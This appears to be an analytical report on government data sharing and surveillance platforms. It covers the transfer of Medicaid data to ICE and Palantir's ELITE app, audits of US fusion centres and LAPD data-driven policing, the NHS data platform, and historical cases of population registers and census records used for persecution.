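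The 22 suing states won on everything else. CMS could share those states' Medicaid data only on people living in the country unlawfully, and only six details about each person: citizenship, immigration status, address, phone number, date of birth and Medicaid number. If it could not separate these from protected information, such as health records or data on citizens, it could share nothing. Chhabria found it hard to imagine that ICE would need sensitive medical information "for any legitimate purpose", but the agencies had not ruled out sharing it.

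The ruling exposes a weakness in purpose limitation. Patients had given their addresses to get health care, and for years official policy had kept those addresses from ICE. But a policy is easier to change than a statute, and the statute favoured ICE. The government's lawyers gave inconsistent answers about whether the new policy would let ICE obtain data about citizens. The limits Chhabria imposed did not cover patients in states that had not sued.

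### What ELITE does with an address

ICE had an app ready for this kind of information. Palantir built Enhanced Leads Identification & Targeting for Enforcement (ELITE) to show potential deportation targets on a map, with a dossier on each person and a "confidence score" for their current address. 404 Media's *ELITE*, published in January 2026, described the app using internal ICE material, procurement records and sworn testimony from an ICE official.

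The user guide, published in 404 Media's *Here is the User Guide for ELITE*, lists HHS among the agencies whose data feed the score. Fortune (2026) and EFF both identify the HHS data as Medicaid data. But HHS also holds immigrants' addresses through other programmes, such as refugee resettlement, so the guide alone does not show how many of ELITE's addresses come from Medicaid. Between August and December 2025, ICE could lawfully use Medicaid data only from states outside the lawsuit.

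Biometric Update's *ICE using data and probability to decide where to detain and arrest* describes how officers use the app. An officer can select a person and see their photograph, name, date of birth and immigration file number. The app also scores, from 0 to 100, how likely the person is to be at the address. The officer can also draw a boundary around a neighbourhood, see everyone inside it whom the system lists as a possible target, and filter the results, for example by criminal history. ICE calls places with many such people "target-rich" in internal documents.

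Drawing a boundary around an area lets ICE use even unreliable addresses. Officers generally need a judge's warrant to enter a home without consent, and the judge will want specific evidence about that home. ICE usually relies on administrative warrants, which its own officials issue, and arrests people in public places such as pavements and car parks. It therefore doesn't need to be sure of any one address, only that enough of the people it wants live nearby.

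If ten people in one apartment complex each have a score of 40, meaning a 40% chance that the person still lives there, a visit to any one door will probably fail. Across the complex, though, ICE can expect to find four of the ten, and the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.6¹⁰, or about 99.4%. The other six would have moved away, and whoever lives at their old addresses now may meet officers looking for someone else.

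This calculation assumes that the errors are independent, which may well be false. If all ten addresses come from the same old file, they could all be out of date. A false link between two people's records can also attach a stranger's address to a target. ICE has not published any test of whether people with a score of 40 turn out to be at home 40% of the time.

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) describes the app much more modestly. In its official list of AI uses (copied in *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*), the department says that ELITE has operated since 7 June 2025 and uses language models only to extract addresses from criminal records and warrants. It also says that officers check the results and that the output is not a "principal basis" for decisions with significant effects on people. DHS therefore decided that ELITE was not "high-impact", a label that would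 have brought stricter safeguards. The entry mentions neither the map nor the confidence score. According to FedScoop, this was the first year Palantir appeared in the list.

Both descriptions could be accurate. Language models may only tidy up addresses, while the rest of the app helps officers choose where to go. But if the app helped ICE choose the car park where it stops someone, it hardly matters to that person which part of the software counts as AI.

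A court case in Oregon raises doubts about the quality of the leads. According to Biometric Update, the judge highlighted testimony that they were, "generally speaking", "not accurate". ICE agents in that case went to an apartment complex after receiving "intelligence" from the Portland field office. One officer called the site "target rich" because several vehicles there had owners with a criminal record or some connection to the immigration system. This testimony comes from one dispute and does not establish an error rate. 404 Media's *Immigrant Rights Lawyers File Lawsuit Over Palantir's ELITE* reports that Just Futures Law, an immigrant rights group, has sued for ICE's records on its Palantir tools, which may provide better evidence.

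### The dataset of 7 January 2026

Chhabria had kept his first injunction in force until 5 January 2026, alongside the new one. On 7 January, CMS sent ICE a dataset on millions of people, including many who were in the country legally.

The correspondence that followed appears in the Attorney General of California's *Plaintiffs' Motion to Enforce the Third Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026). The states asked for confirmation that ICE would not receive data on people with permission to live in the United States. On 6 February the government's lawyers replied that even a green card, which grants permanent residence, did not completely settle whether someone was in the country legally, because the holder could still face deportation for a crime. Two weeks later they wrote that ICE was "still trying to wrap its arms around" the unclear cases in a "large and complex" dataset.

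The lawyers eventually explained that CMS had sent data on people whom its database recorded as non-citizens, a group that includes refugees and students on valid visas. The court had allowed the sharing of data only on people living in the country unlawfully, which is a much smaller group. ICE offered to filter the data down to people with final deportation orders, but the states took this offer as evidence that the dataset contained others.

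The government may have made a careless error or read the order more broadly than the judge intended. The states accused it of deliberately disregarding parts of the order. The lawyers' comments on green cards suggest that at least some of the trouble came from a real disagreement over who counts as lawfully resident.

Throughout this exchange, the lawyers said that ICE had not loaded the data into any system its officers used. On 13 March they repeated that the data remained outside ICE's enforcement databases, and later that month they promised that ICE would delete the data. *Gov't Pauses Medicaid Data Use For ICE Amid Injunction Fight* (Adlin, 2026) reported that at a hearing on 30 April the government agreed to stop using the 22 states' Medicaid data until Judge Chhabria clarified his order. Chhabria warned that if the government could not be careful enough, "then it can't use the information".

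In late May, Chhabria paused all data sharing between CMS and ICE for immigration enforcement, NPR reports. By then, federal officials had admitted that the 7 January dataset went beyond his order and that another dataset, on refugees in Minnesota, included American citizens.

ICE was supposed to have deleted the January data, but in July the Justice Department disclosed that CMS had inadvertently sent ICE the same dataset again while trying to share data from states outside the lawsuit. ICE staff deleted the new file. A wider search the next day found that half a dozen users still had copies of the original. Alberto Briseno, a section chief in ICE's investigations branch, told the court that he knew of no other copies, but that the searches had revealed "technological difficulties" in promising that ICE had found every version.

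On 16 July the states disclosed that ICE had also passed the dataset to Palantir. The states asked how the government knew that its contractors had deleted the data. The government replied that ICE had shared the data in a Microsoft Teams chat and that they were no longer there. It also supplied a redacted transcript in which ICE staff appear to ask Palantir to delete the file. Palantir told NPR that the dataset "was purged pursuant to government instruction".

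The main evidence for the purge is therefore the request and Palantir's own statement. Palantir may well have done what it was asked, and it had good reason to. But deleting a file from a chat does not delete copies that people have downloaded, and ICE had just found such copies among its own staff after believing it had deleted the data.

Nothing published so far establishes that this dataset reached ELITE or led to an arrest. The lawyers' assurances up to March suggest that it did not, and Briseno said that ICE had not used the file it received the second time. But those assurances covered ICE's own systems, and NPR gives no date or reason for the transfer to Palantir. Palantir's statement did not address whether its staff had checked that they were allowed to have the data.

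### The court's ruling in September

By July the Justice Department was asking Chhabria to let ICE have data on more people, potentially every immigrant without some form of permanent status. He partly answered the request at a hearing on 3 September 2026, when he ruled out access to data on immigrants with valid, unexpired visas, according to Becker's *California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data*.

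Chhabria was also sceptical about two other groups. The first came to the country as children and have temporary protection from deportation under a programme called DACA. The second have Temporary Protected Status, which the government grants when war or disaster makes it unsafe to return home. "They are here lawfully," he said, and he did not see why their temporary status should matter. He left the point open and ordered the 22 states and the government to agree on the scope of the injunction, according to Law360's *Calif. Judge Seeks Clearer Limits On ICE Use Of Medicaid Data*.

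Other health department data may follow the same route. In a separate case, Law360's *NY Judge Won't Block HHS Sharing Of Aid Recipients' Info* reports that a federal judge in New York refused to block an HHS plan to share aid recipients' information with other agencies, including DHS. The charities that brought the case had failed to show that recipients faced irreparable harm.

### What the shared vendor contributed

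ICE received the Medicaid data because officials decided to share them, not because two departments used the same supplier. A statute supported part of that decision, and CMS itself sent the data. Nothing in the published court record suggests that the data passed through a link between Palantir instances at HHS and ICE. ICE could have received the same addresses if HHS had used a different company, or only spreadsheets.

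Palantir's contribution came afterwards, with its ELITE app. ELITE can turn millions of rows of data into points on a map, combine them with addresses from elsewhere and estimate which are current. The raw file is of limited use to an officer deciding where to go. Another contractor could have built a similar app, and ICE already had its own database for locating people it wanted to deport. But Palantir had worked for the agency for years and knew its systems. According to Biometric Update, the contract behind ICE's case management software could be worth nearly $160m, and ICE added almost $30m to it in April 2025, about two months before ELITE went into operation. With the platform in place, ICE could add a new source of addresses without buying a new system.

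The platform may also have given ICE more reason to ask other departments for their records, because each new source of addresses can improve the scores. This is an inference, and most of the documents needed to test it, such as internal records of why ICE wanted Medicaid data, are not public.

The case gives less support to the idea that Palantir's software is inherently prone to leaks. The most embarrassing failures involved a file in a chat and copies that individual staff had kept, which the platform's access controls and audit trail could not cover. If ICE had kept the dataset only in a well-run platform that recorded everyone who opened or exported it, Briseno might have been able to tell the judge where every copy was. Palantir could fairly cite this in favour of its product. But the platform would also have made millions of addresses much easier to search, including those that ICE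 had no right to hold.

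## What evaluations of fusion centres and shared data platforms found

Auditors and researchers have tested several times, mostly in the United States, whether being able to search many records together lets officials do things they couldn't do before. They have often found less new capability than either supporters or critics of data integration platforms expected.

### What American fusion centres produced

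A fusion centre is a state or local office that pools intelligence from police forces and other agencies. The US government has helped pay for them since 2003, because officials blamed the September 2001 attacks partly on agencies that had failed to share what they knew. There were 72 fusion centres by 2012.

The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations spent two years examining fusion centres. Tom Coburn, a Republican, led the inquiry, and Carl Levin, a Democrat, also signed its report, *Federal Support for and Involvement in State and Local Fusion Centers* (2012). DHS officers at the centres turned local information into draft intelligence reports and sent them to Washington, where reviewers decided whether to publish them to other agencies. The subcommittee's staff read all 610 drafts from the 13 months to the end of April 2010, though evaluators of such systems rarely read the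 output.

Reviewers had cancelled 188 of the drafts, nearly a third, often because they contained nothing useful or risked breaking rules on privacy and civil liberties. Of the 386 unclassified reports they published, only 94 had any connection to terrorism. The staff called the intelligence "oftentimes shoddy, rarely timely" and found that some of it came from already public sources, according to Government Executive's *Homeland Security’s fusion centers lambasted in Senate report*. Some DHS officials privately agreed, and one called part of the reporting "a bunch of crap" while the department was publicly praising the centres, according to the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight's *Senate Report Silent on Fusion Center Reliance on Contractors*.

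DHS could not work out how much fusion centres had cost. Its estimates ranged from $289m to $1.4bn since 2003, because it gave grants to the states and let them decide how much went to the centres. Some centres barely existed, such as a planned one in Philadelphia that had gone years without premises. Failures like these reflect poor management and are weak evidence about whether combining data works.

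The department credited the centres with helping to uncover attacks, including a 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway (*Anti-terror data centers criticized*, Los Angeles Times, 2012). The Senate staff looked into such claims and found no case in which a centre had made a "clear and unique intelligence contribution" to catching a terrorist or disrupting a plot. That test is hard to pass, because a centre could be useful without being unique, for example by helping the FBI finish in two days what would have taken a week.

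In three other cases, the staff thought that centres might have been a hindrance. In November 2011 the Illinois centre reported that a hacker in Russia had broken into a water company's control system and burned out a pump. The pump had failed, and the system's log showed a login from Russia several months earlier. But the login belonged to a contractor who had been on holiday there, and federal investigators found no sign of an attack. The analysts had wrongly connected two accurate records, and a phone call to the contractor would have cleared up the mistake.

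Reviewers cancelled 40 of the 610 drafts after raising concerns about civil liberties or privacy. One draft described a motorcycle club's leaflet that told members to be polite to any police officer who stopped them. The review in Washington kept these reports from reaching other federal agencies. But DHS kept files on citizens, possibly in breach of the Privacy Act, which limits what federal agencies can hold about people. The review also covered only what the centres sent to Washington. Dansky (2012), in *Senate Homeland Security Committee Misses the Mark*, pointed out for the American Civil Liberties Union that nobody knows how many similar reports the centres gave to local police.

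The Senate staff also found that contractors sometimes outnumbered government employees at the centres, but did not ask what those contractors were doing. POGO thinks some may have been directing intelligence work that the law reserves for public officials.

### The defence of the centres, and later audits

DHS called the report "out-of-date and misleading". It said the staff had relied on limited data two to three years old, refused to look at relevant intelligence, and described problems the department had already fixed. Joe Lieberman, who chaired the full Senate homeland security committee, also rejected the subcommittee's main conclusion. Government Executive's *Defenders of fusion centers hit back at Senate panel’s criticisms* (2012) quotes his claim that the centres had helped generate "hundreds of tips and leads" behind FBI investigations then under way. He added that the staff should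 have read the finished reports that Washington analysts wrote from the centres' raw material.

This last objection has some force, since information that looks worthless alone may matter to an analyst who has other pieces. But it doesn't justify the 188 drafts that reviewers rejected. Lieberman's count of tips and leads also measures activity, and he did not say how many of those investigations would have begun anyway.

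Thomas O'Reilly, who had run a Justice Department programme for reporting suspicious activity, made a better argument when he told Government Executive that it was unrealistic to judge the centres on terrorism alone, since they also worked on street crime. Eight police and security associations likewise defended an "all crimes approach". The Senate staff had read reports written for a federal counterterrorism department, so they could not tell how useful the centres were to a detective investigating a robbery.

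If O'Reilly is right, though, the centres are also an example of function creep, the gradual use of a system for purposes beyond its original one. Congress funded them to prevent terrorism, but local police used them for many other purposes.

Congress's audit office, the GAO, returned to the subject in November 2014 with *Information Sharing*, which records that the centres scored about 92 out of 100 on average in DHS's assessment for 2013. The score measures whether a centre has procedures for receiving, analysing and sharing information, not whether those procedures have made anyone safer. DHS had also drawn up 45 performance measures, some of which covered outcomes, such as whether a centre's work had influenced its partners' security decisions. Tracking the money remained a problem. States had wrongly labelled about $60m of projects as fusion centre work in 2012, and GAO did not accept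 until 2016 that DHS was checking the figures properly.

The California State Auditor is conducting a new audit of the state's main fusion centre and two local ones. The plan in *California Fusion Centers* focuses on whether the centres obey the law and how agencies use sensitive personal data, so the audit may reveal more about the centres' risks than their benefits.

### Two and a half years with the Los Angeles police

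Audits of this kind seldom describe anyone using the data. For *Big Data Surveillance* (2017), the sociologist Sarah Brayne observed people using it at the Los Angeles Police Department, which began using Palantir in 2011. She interviewed and observed 75 people over two and a half years, and went back to 31 of them to follow how the technology spread. She rode in patrol cars and a helicopter, sat with analysts as they answered detectives' requests, and interviewed staff at the regional fusion centre and at Palantir. The department's divisions adopted new tools at different times, so she could compare divisions with and without them and observe some as they adopted them.

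Brayne identified five changes and judged that two of them mostly quantified what police already did. Police had always watched people they considered dangerous and patrolled high-crime areas. Now they also gave those people scores, and software from another company, PredPol, marked areas on a map with boxes. Many patrol officers were unimpressed, and one sergeant told her, "I already know where the crime's at."

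Automatic alerts were a bigger change. A detective could enter a pattern in Palantir once, such as robberies of cannabis clinics by a man of a certain height, and get a message when something matched instead of repeating the search.

Brayne considered two changes fundamental, and both concerned whose records the police could see. One was the inclusion of people who had never had contact with the police. Cameras that read number plates record every passing car. After a series of copper wire thefts, officers drew a circle around each of the three sites and searched Palantir for plates that the cameras had recorded near all three at the relevant times. This led them to the car. Combining the records made this possible, because a list of cars near one site might contain hundreds of innocent drivers, but few people would have a reason to pass all three sites at those times.

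The same tools also collected information on people who were merely connected to a suspect. An officer could click on a man's name and see his relatives, lovers, colleagues, phones and cars, and could ask for an alert if any of those people later came into contact with the police or another agency. One detective used the number of times other officers had searched for a name as a kind of evidence, reasoning that the police have little reason to look up an innocent person repeatedly. "Just because you haven't been arrested doesn't mean you haven't been caught," he said. But officers search for some people more than others because of where they live or whom they know, so the number partly measures police habits.

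The other fundamental change was the use of data from institutions that have nothing to do with crime. Brayne found police using information from toll passes, utility bills and debt collectors. Staff told her they were working on adding hospital camera feeds and the names, addresses and phone numbers of pizza chains' customers. Los Angeles County also planned to merge records of each person's dealings with the police, health services, mental health services and child welfare under one identity number, with the stated purpose of improving services. Brayne's earlier research had found that people with a history of arrest or imprisonment tend to avoid hospitals, banks and other places that keep formal records, and she expected this kind of sharing to increase that avoidance. Medicaid officials later gave a court similar evidence about immigrants.

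The department did not always know what it wanted the data for. At industry conferences, sales representatives would demonstrate a military use of the software and ask whether the police would like something similar. Brayne had expected police to describe a problem and ask companies for a solution, but this happened less often. One civilian employee described the policy as collecting "more and more and more data" in the hope that something good would happen, and called this wishful thinking.

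Brayne chose Los Angeles because it was unusually advanced, so other forces at the time were probably doing less. She studied how police work changed and did not measure whether the changes reduced crime.

### A list of people the police could not find

The Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General later examined the scoring scheme in its *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019). The scheme was part of a programme called LASER, which aimed to reduce gun violence by concentrating on a few "chronic offenders" in each area. Originally, a person received five points each for gang membership, being on parole or probation, a previous arrest with a handgun, and a violent crime on their record. Each contact with the police added one point.

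The last rule could create a feedback loop, with stops raising a person's score and a higher score leading to more stops. A gang member on parole starts with 10 points. If officers stop him once a month for ten months, he reaches 20, the same score as someone who meets all four of the serious criteria and has not been stopped. Department staff told the reviewers that only contacts involving a gun counted, but no document the reviewers received defined the term. An officer had earlier told Brayne that stopping a man for jaywalking one day and for not using his turn signal the next made "two points".

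Analysts used Palantir to check each candidate's history and produce a bulletin with the person's photograph, address, car and recent police contacts. Each area's list had the 12 people with the most points. Each bulletin warned officers that the person was not wanted and that the bulletin alone did not justify stopping them.

The reviewers found that areas differed widely in how they chose and documented people, which they attributed to vague procedures and a lack of central oversight. Most people had few or no recorded contacts with the police after being listed. Officers often reported that they had looked for a listed person but could not find them. The reviewers could not clearly connect most of the stops and arrests in the database with the programme.

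LASER also sent extra patrols to particular places. Crime in those places fell overall as officers spent more time there, but the results varied by area and by quarter, and the reviewers warned against drawing strong conclusions. The department ended LASER the following month.

The software apparently worked, since analysts could use it to compile a person's history and print a bulletin. But nobody could show that the bulletins prevented violence, and whether a person's face appeared on one depended partly on which police area they lived in.

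### A $150m system that agents stopped using

Some systems that combine data achieve little because their intended users avoid them. Homeland Security Investigations, the part of ICE that investigates smuggling and other cross-border crime, spent more than $150m on its own analytics platform, RAVEn. In August 2026 the DHS inspector general reported that agents in six of the eleven field offices examined had largely stopped using it. ICE has begun to shut it down.

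Tang (2026) argues in *ICE cancels a $5 million to $10 million visa-vetting competition* that moving to a platform that already works is "the sound engineering call" after such a failure. RAVEn does support the case for buying. An agency that builds its own platform carries the whole risk of failure, while a buyer can first ask existing customers how well the product works.

It is only one case, however. The Ministry of Justice built Splink itself, and court and probation staff use it, but five East Midlands police forces are leaving Nectar, which runs on a bought product. Older DHS systems had a similar problem with reluctant users. HSToday's *OIG Report Highlights How DHS Partners Did Not Always Use DHS Technology* says an inspector general advised the department to weigh the cost of modernising its information-sharing network against how much people use it.

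Moving poor records to a better product also doesn't correct them. In October 2026, ICE decided to move the case files for visa screening onto Palantir's Foundry. The inspector general had sampled 120 of those files in 2022 and found that 13 (about 11%) lacked enough support for the analysts' conclusions. Failed data transfers had also left some case notes incomplete. Tang found that all three resulting recommendations were still open and that ICE's justification for the move included no plan to check the records when they arrive. Officers may therefore read the same unsupported conclusions in the new system. The justification also didn't explain why ICE had chosen Palantir.

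### Whether the NHS platform helps patients

The FDP should be easier to evaluate than a counterterrorism programme, because hospitals already record operations and waiting times. According to *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?* (Powell, 2026), a briefing for MPs, the government expects it to help hospitals schedule operating theatres, treat people on waiting lists faster, discharge patients sooner and spend less time on manual reporting. The MP Andrew George said at the Health and Social Care Committee in June 2026 that a health minister had in April put the benefit at up to £2.4bn over time.

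That would be about seven times the contract's maximum cost of £330m. But hospitals also spend their own money and staff time on the platform. Matt Hennessy, the Greater Manchester data chief, told the committee that nobody has properly established this local cost, which he thinks makes adopting the platform a risk.

Results so far differ widely between trusts. George said a Financial Times article reported an 84% fall in outpatient waiting lists at Chelsea and Westminster, and worsening results at about a third of trusts. His colleague Ben Coleman, whose constituency includes the hospital, took the same article to mean that the hospital was getting 84% of the platform's benefit. These are different claims, so the 84% figure is not safe to use, but either would mean that the gains are very uneven.

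Hennessy offered a plausible reason for this. A survey of his professional network found that the platform helps organisations that had relied on spreadsheets and written records, for which "any form of digitisation will feel better". Organisations that already had good systems gain less. Greater Manchester's regional health board built its own system, which Hennessy says can match anything the FDP does for such a board and also includes data from GPs and social care. He has an interest in defending that system, but Sarah Scobie of the Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, agreed that some organisations were already doing much of what the FDP offers.

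Scobie was more concerned that nobody knows what would have happened without the platform. Suppose a hospital's waiting list falls from 20,000 to 18,000 in the year after it joins. If 1,200 of those 2,000 names were "ghost patients" who no longer needed treatment, the number of real patients waiting fell by only 800. If similar hospitals without the platform cut their lists by 600 real patients in the same year, only about 200 of the fall can be attributed to the platform, though a press release could truthfully report a fall of 2,000.

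Finding similar hospitals is difficult. Trusts that join early may have keener managers, who would have improved things anyway, while those with the worst problems may have the most room to recover. The gradual rollout helps, because evaluators can compare trusts that have joined with those still waiting, much as Brayne compared police divisions. But NHS England has asked all hospital, community and mental health providers to use the platform's core products by 2028–29, though Hennessy doubts they will manage it. If they did, no providers would be left for comparison, so evaluators need to collect their data before then.

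NHS England hired Imperial College Projects in February 2026 to independently evaluate the platform, including its economic impact. The evaluation is due in 2029, long after the decision on whether to keep the contract and more than a year after the NHS plans to start looking for a successor. Coleman suggested that officials had already made up their minds. Scobie suspected instead that they had taken longer than planned to award the evaluation contract. Asked whether she was sceptical of the benefits, she replied, "I don't think we know yet." The NHS may choose its next platform without knowing whether this one worked, unless Imperial publishes useful findings early.

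### Why poor results are little comfort

To stop an attack, a fusion centre needs information that is correct, arrives in time and reaches someone who will act on it, but it needs much less to put an innocent person under suspicion. The Illinois report was useless against terrorism, but it still presented a contractor's holiday login as a Russian cyberattack. In Los Angeles, a stop that found nothing could still add a point to a man's score. A system can therefore fail at its official purpose for years while still harming people, and the failure may prolong the harm if officials respond by collecting more data.

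Past failures are also a poor guide to what newer tools will do, because the failures had different causes. RAVEn's agents wanted a system worth using, and a vendor can sell them one. Fusion centres were often late with their reports, and language models can read and draft much faster than the analysts of 2010. The Los Angeles police often could not find the people on their lists, and the ELITE app targets that problem by scoring how likely someone is to be at a given address.

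Better software does much less to correct a groundless tip or a rule that puts the wrong person on a list. The Los Angeles reviewers traced the inconsistent lists to weak procedures and oversight, which a police force can't fix by upgrading its search tools. Upgraded tools will help its officers find more of the people on the list, including those who shouldn't be on it.

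## What the history of state surveillance shows about joined records

When Germany occupied the Netherlands in 1940, the country had one of Europe's most complete population registers, built for reasons unrelated to persecution. Municipalities had kept registers since 1850, and from 1938 they held a separate card for each resident, which clerks updated when the person moved or married. *The Dark Side of Numbers* (Seltzer and Anderson, 2001) quotes H. W. Methorst, the head of the national statistics office, who promised in 1938 that the system would follow each person "from cradle to grave". He expected it to simplify local administration and help social research.

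### The Dutch register under German occupation

The occupiers first planned to compile a list of Jews from the existing cards. *Het belang van Jodenregistratie voor de vernietiging van joden* (Tammes, 2009) reports that Jacob Lentz, the Dutch civil servant who supervised the registers, told them this would not work. The cards recorded whether someone belonged to a Jewish congregation, but the German definition depended on how many Jewish grandparents a person had, and tracing grandparents through older records would take years.

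In January 1941 the Germans ordered everyone with at least one Jewish grandparent to fill in a form. Very few people refused. Many assumed that officials could find the same facts in government or congregation records anyway, which made them more willing to answer truthfully. Clerks then marked the population cards of Jewish residents with a "J" and attached a clip to each so they could find the cards quickly.

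By late August the central register listed 160,820 people, of whom the Germans classed 140,552 as Jews. Friedrich Wimmer, the German commissioner for administration and justice, recommended it to the police and courts as a "central information point". He stressed that it was closely connected to the ordinary population register, so changes of address would reach it quickly.

But the addresses on the forms went out of date, so in 1942 the occupiers made municipalities send fresh lists to the office that organised deportations. Most provinces had to deliver theirs, in alphabetical order and in five copies, by 15 July, the day the first deportation train left the transit camp at Westerbork.

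The register also let officials check what people had told them. The Germans exempted many Jews with non-Jewish spouses from deportation, and 18,886 people had reported such a marriage in 1941. Lentz's office thought the figure unreliable, so the occupiers demanded new declarations. By the end of November 1942, only about 9,500 people had made one. Tammes thinks thousands more might have received exemptions if nobody had counted the first answers.

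### How much difference the register made

About 73% of Dutch Jews died in the Holocaust, compared with 40% in Belgium and 25% in France. Seltzer and Anderson attribute much of the difference to the register. They note that Jewish refugees living in the Netherlands died at a lower rate than Dutch Jews, and think the best explanation is that many refugees avoided registering.

Later research weakens this explanation. In *Surviving the Holocaust*, Tammes (2017) matched a 1941 registration list of more than 77,000 Amsterdam Jews to lists of the dead. Jews born abroad had a 25% lower risk of death than those born in the Netherlands. But everyone in the study was on the registration list, so avoiding registration cannot explain the difference. In *The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival*, Croes (2006) found no difference in survival between Jews of Dutch and German nationality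 across the country.

Survival rates also differed between towns that had registered their Jewish residents in the same way. In Enschede 52% survived, and in Winschoten 12%. Survival was lower where more of the local police were pro-German. Croes concludes that registration could at most make persecution easier.

Tammes's 2009 study compared 21 countries and areas as well as the Dutch municipalities, and found that registration alone had no significant effect on survival. In Denmark, which had no register of Jews, more than 90% survived. But in nearly all the other places without a full registration beforehand, at least 80% died. Many Jews there lived close together, and local police or neighbours were willing to point them out.

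These comparisons show that the Nazis could murder most of a country's Jews without a register, but not that the Dutch register was harmless. If every town had the same register, it cannot explain why death rates differed between towns, but it could have raised the rate in all of them. The countries without registration were mostly in eastern Europe, where the killing took a different form, so they are a poor guide to what would have happened in Amsterdam without a register. Police there went out in the evenings with addresses and took thousands of Jews from their homes.

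The register was much less useful for finding people who had left home. Croes estimates that at least 12,000 Jews were caught in hiding, and it took informers, police and bounty hunters to find them. One group of 54 paid Dutch Nazis caught about 8,370 Jews, some of them in hiding. The identity card that Lentz designed, which carried a photograph and a fingerprint, also made hiding dangerous. According to the Jewish Cultural Quarter's *Identity Cards and Forgeries*, it was harder to forge than the cards of any other occupied European country, and officials could check it against a central registry.

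Destroying the records could help only if done in time. In Athens, the Italians destroyed their lists of Jews before they withdrew, and a rabbi, Elia Barzilai, refused to supply a new one. The Germans then ordered Jews to register in person at the synagogue. British aircraft bombed Lentz's offices in April 1944 and destroyed most of the original Dutch forms, but by then most of the deportation trains had left. After the war, the Dutch government removed religion from the census and the population register.

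Records containing only a name, a current address and a label were enough to do this damage. A judge let ICE receive the same kind of details from Medicaid. Deportation under a court's supervision is not comparable to genocide, but a dataset can be dangerous without containing anyone's medical history.

### A promise of confidentiality in the United States

The American census law of 1929 promised that nobody would use a person's answers to harm them. In 1939, the Justice Department and military intelligence proposed opening individual census records to investigators. The director of the Census Bureau, William Austin, resisted, and the government dropped the plan. Austin was forced to retire in early 1941. According to Anderson and Seltzer's *Discussion*, his successor, J. C. Capt, began working to weaken the law within days of his appointment.

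Capt's first bill passed the Senate but stalled in the House of Representatives. After Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, he asked for an executive order but did not get one. He then had an amendment lifting the promise added to the Second War Powers Act, which became law in March 1942.

The bureau had already begun to help. Two days after Pearl Harbor, it published the first of several special reports on people of Japanese ancestry. In January 1942 it gave the army counts for each census tract, a small area within a city, and it later supplied maps showing how many Japanese Americans lived on each block. It also sent Calvert Dedrick, a senior statistician, to San Francisco to help plan the removal. Capt told Dedrick by telegram not to be "hampered by old Bureau habits". The army then removed and interned about 120,000 people, most of them American citizens.

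The bureau could do all of this without giving out a name. Seltzer and Anderson call such counts mesodata, meaning statistics for areas small enough to help plan an operation on the ground. An officer who knows that 40 Japanese Americans live on one block can send a truck there without knowing who they are. ELITE's maps of "target-rich" areas work in a similar way, although the app also has a file on each person.

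For decades the bureau denied that it had released names as well. Scientific American's *Confirmed* reports that in 2007 the two researchers found memos showing that it had. In August 1943 the Treasury secretary asked for the names and locations of everyone of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area, and the bureau supplied them within seven days. William Seltzer inferred from the speed that such requests were routine. That is plausible, but the memos cover only the Washington area, and the army had removed people of Japanese ancestry from the West Coast well before then.

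The army would probably have interned the same people without the census, because it ordered them to report and most obeyed, but the census made the planning faster and more accurate. The episode is more worrying as an example of how legal protection can fail. The Census Bureau had a strong tradition of confidentiality, yet it lost that protection partly because its own new director campaigned to remove it, and the courts did not stop the internment.

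According to Anderson, Congress restored census confidentiality in 1947 and removed most of the remaining authority to release individual records in 1976. Those laws still allow the Census Bureau to publish small-area counts. In the early 2000s, the bureau gave the Department of Homeland Security figures on Arab Americans by postal code. A bureau official said this information was already public.

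In the twentieth-century cases they studied, Seltzer and Anderson found that professional zeal and bureaucratic opportunism mattered more than ideology. Lentz wanted a perfect register, and Capt wanted public recognition for his bureau's war work. Officials like these could be dangerous in any system that rewards them for making data more useful.

### IBM's German subsidiary

In 1910 Herman Hollerith, the American inventor of the punch-card machine, licensed his patents to a German salesman, Willy Heidinger, who founded the company Dehomag. Dehomag nearly went bankrupt after the First World War. The American firm that became IBM then bought it out and left Heidinger with 10%, according to American Heritage's *Hitler and IBM*. Clerks recorded facts such as age, occupation or religion as holes punched in cards, which the machines sorted and counted far faster than people could.

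Edwin Black, an American journalist, argued in *IBM and the Holocaust* (2001) that this technology let the Nazis automate persecution and made the Holocaust faster and deadlier. The Christian Science Monitor's *An eager vendor in deadly computations* summarises his case. Germany leased several thousand machines from Dehomag for its censuses and other work. Leasing made IBM a continuing supplier, because Dehomag serviced the machines and sold the cards they used. Black therefore argued that IBM could not claim ignorance of what its customer was doing.

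Reviewers attacked the book on several grounds. Times Higher Education accused Black of "backshadowing", or judging people as if they should have known how events would turn out. This objection is reasonable for IBM's decisions in 1933 but weaker for those it made after the war began. It also concerns the company's guilt, not whether the machines changed what happened.

Frederick Allen wrote in American Heritage that many concentration camps used the machines, but that they were so scarce that one SS office had none until 1943. Black replied in the same magazine, in *Holocaust Revisionism?*, that nearly everything Allen knew about the subject was second-hand or third-hand.

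The Dutch records make Black's stronger claims hard to accept, at least for that country. Lentz hired a Hollerith machine, but he used it to process and count the registration forms. The deportation office worked from cards that typists had copied and from lists that municipalities sent. Tammes reports that two historians, Gudrun Exner and Peter Schimany, doubt that officials used the 1939 census to draw up transport lists in Austria in early 1941, because the addresses were old and not yet on cards, but think the census statistics helped the Nazis plan the transports. Punch cards therefore probably made the German state better at counting and planning, while much of the work of finding individuals relied on paper files and policemen.

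IBM had little power to stop its customer. Its president, Thomas Watson, returned a medal that Hitler's government had given him, but the machines kept running. Once Germany and the United States were at war, the German authorities put IBM's German subsidiary, Dehomag, under a German custodian. A supplier can refuse new business, but it may be unable to take back equipment already on a hostile government's territory. A cloud software vendor, by contrast, can switch off access or stop sending updates from abroad.

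The people who ran the machines may have had more opportunity to resist. The science writer Timandra Harkness credits an early computer expert with sabotaging punch-card work to save lives. Admirers of René Carmille, who ran France's statistical service and died in the Dachau concentration camp, say the same of him. Seltzer and Anderson judge Carmille more harshly, counting him among several officials whose plans for new data collection exposed Jews to further danger.

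### What the Stasi needed

In 1989, East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time employees and between 173,000 and 189,000 unofficial informers in a country of about 16.4 million people. That is one full-time employee for every 180 residents and one informer for roughly every 90. The Stasi needed so many people because someone had to open the letters, listen to the calls, write the reports and then read them. Software that can do some of this reading would reduce the number needed.

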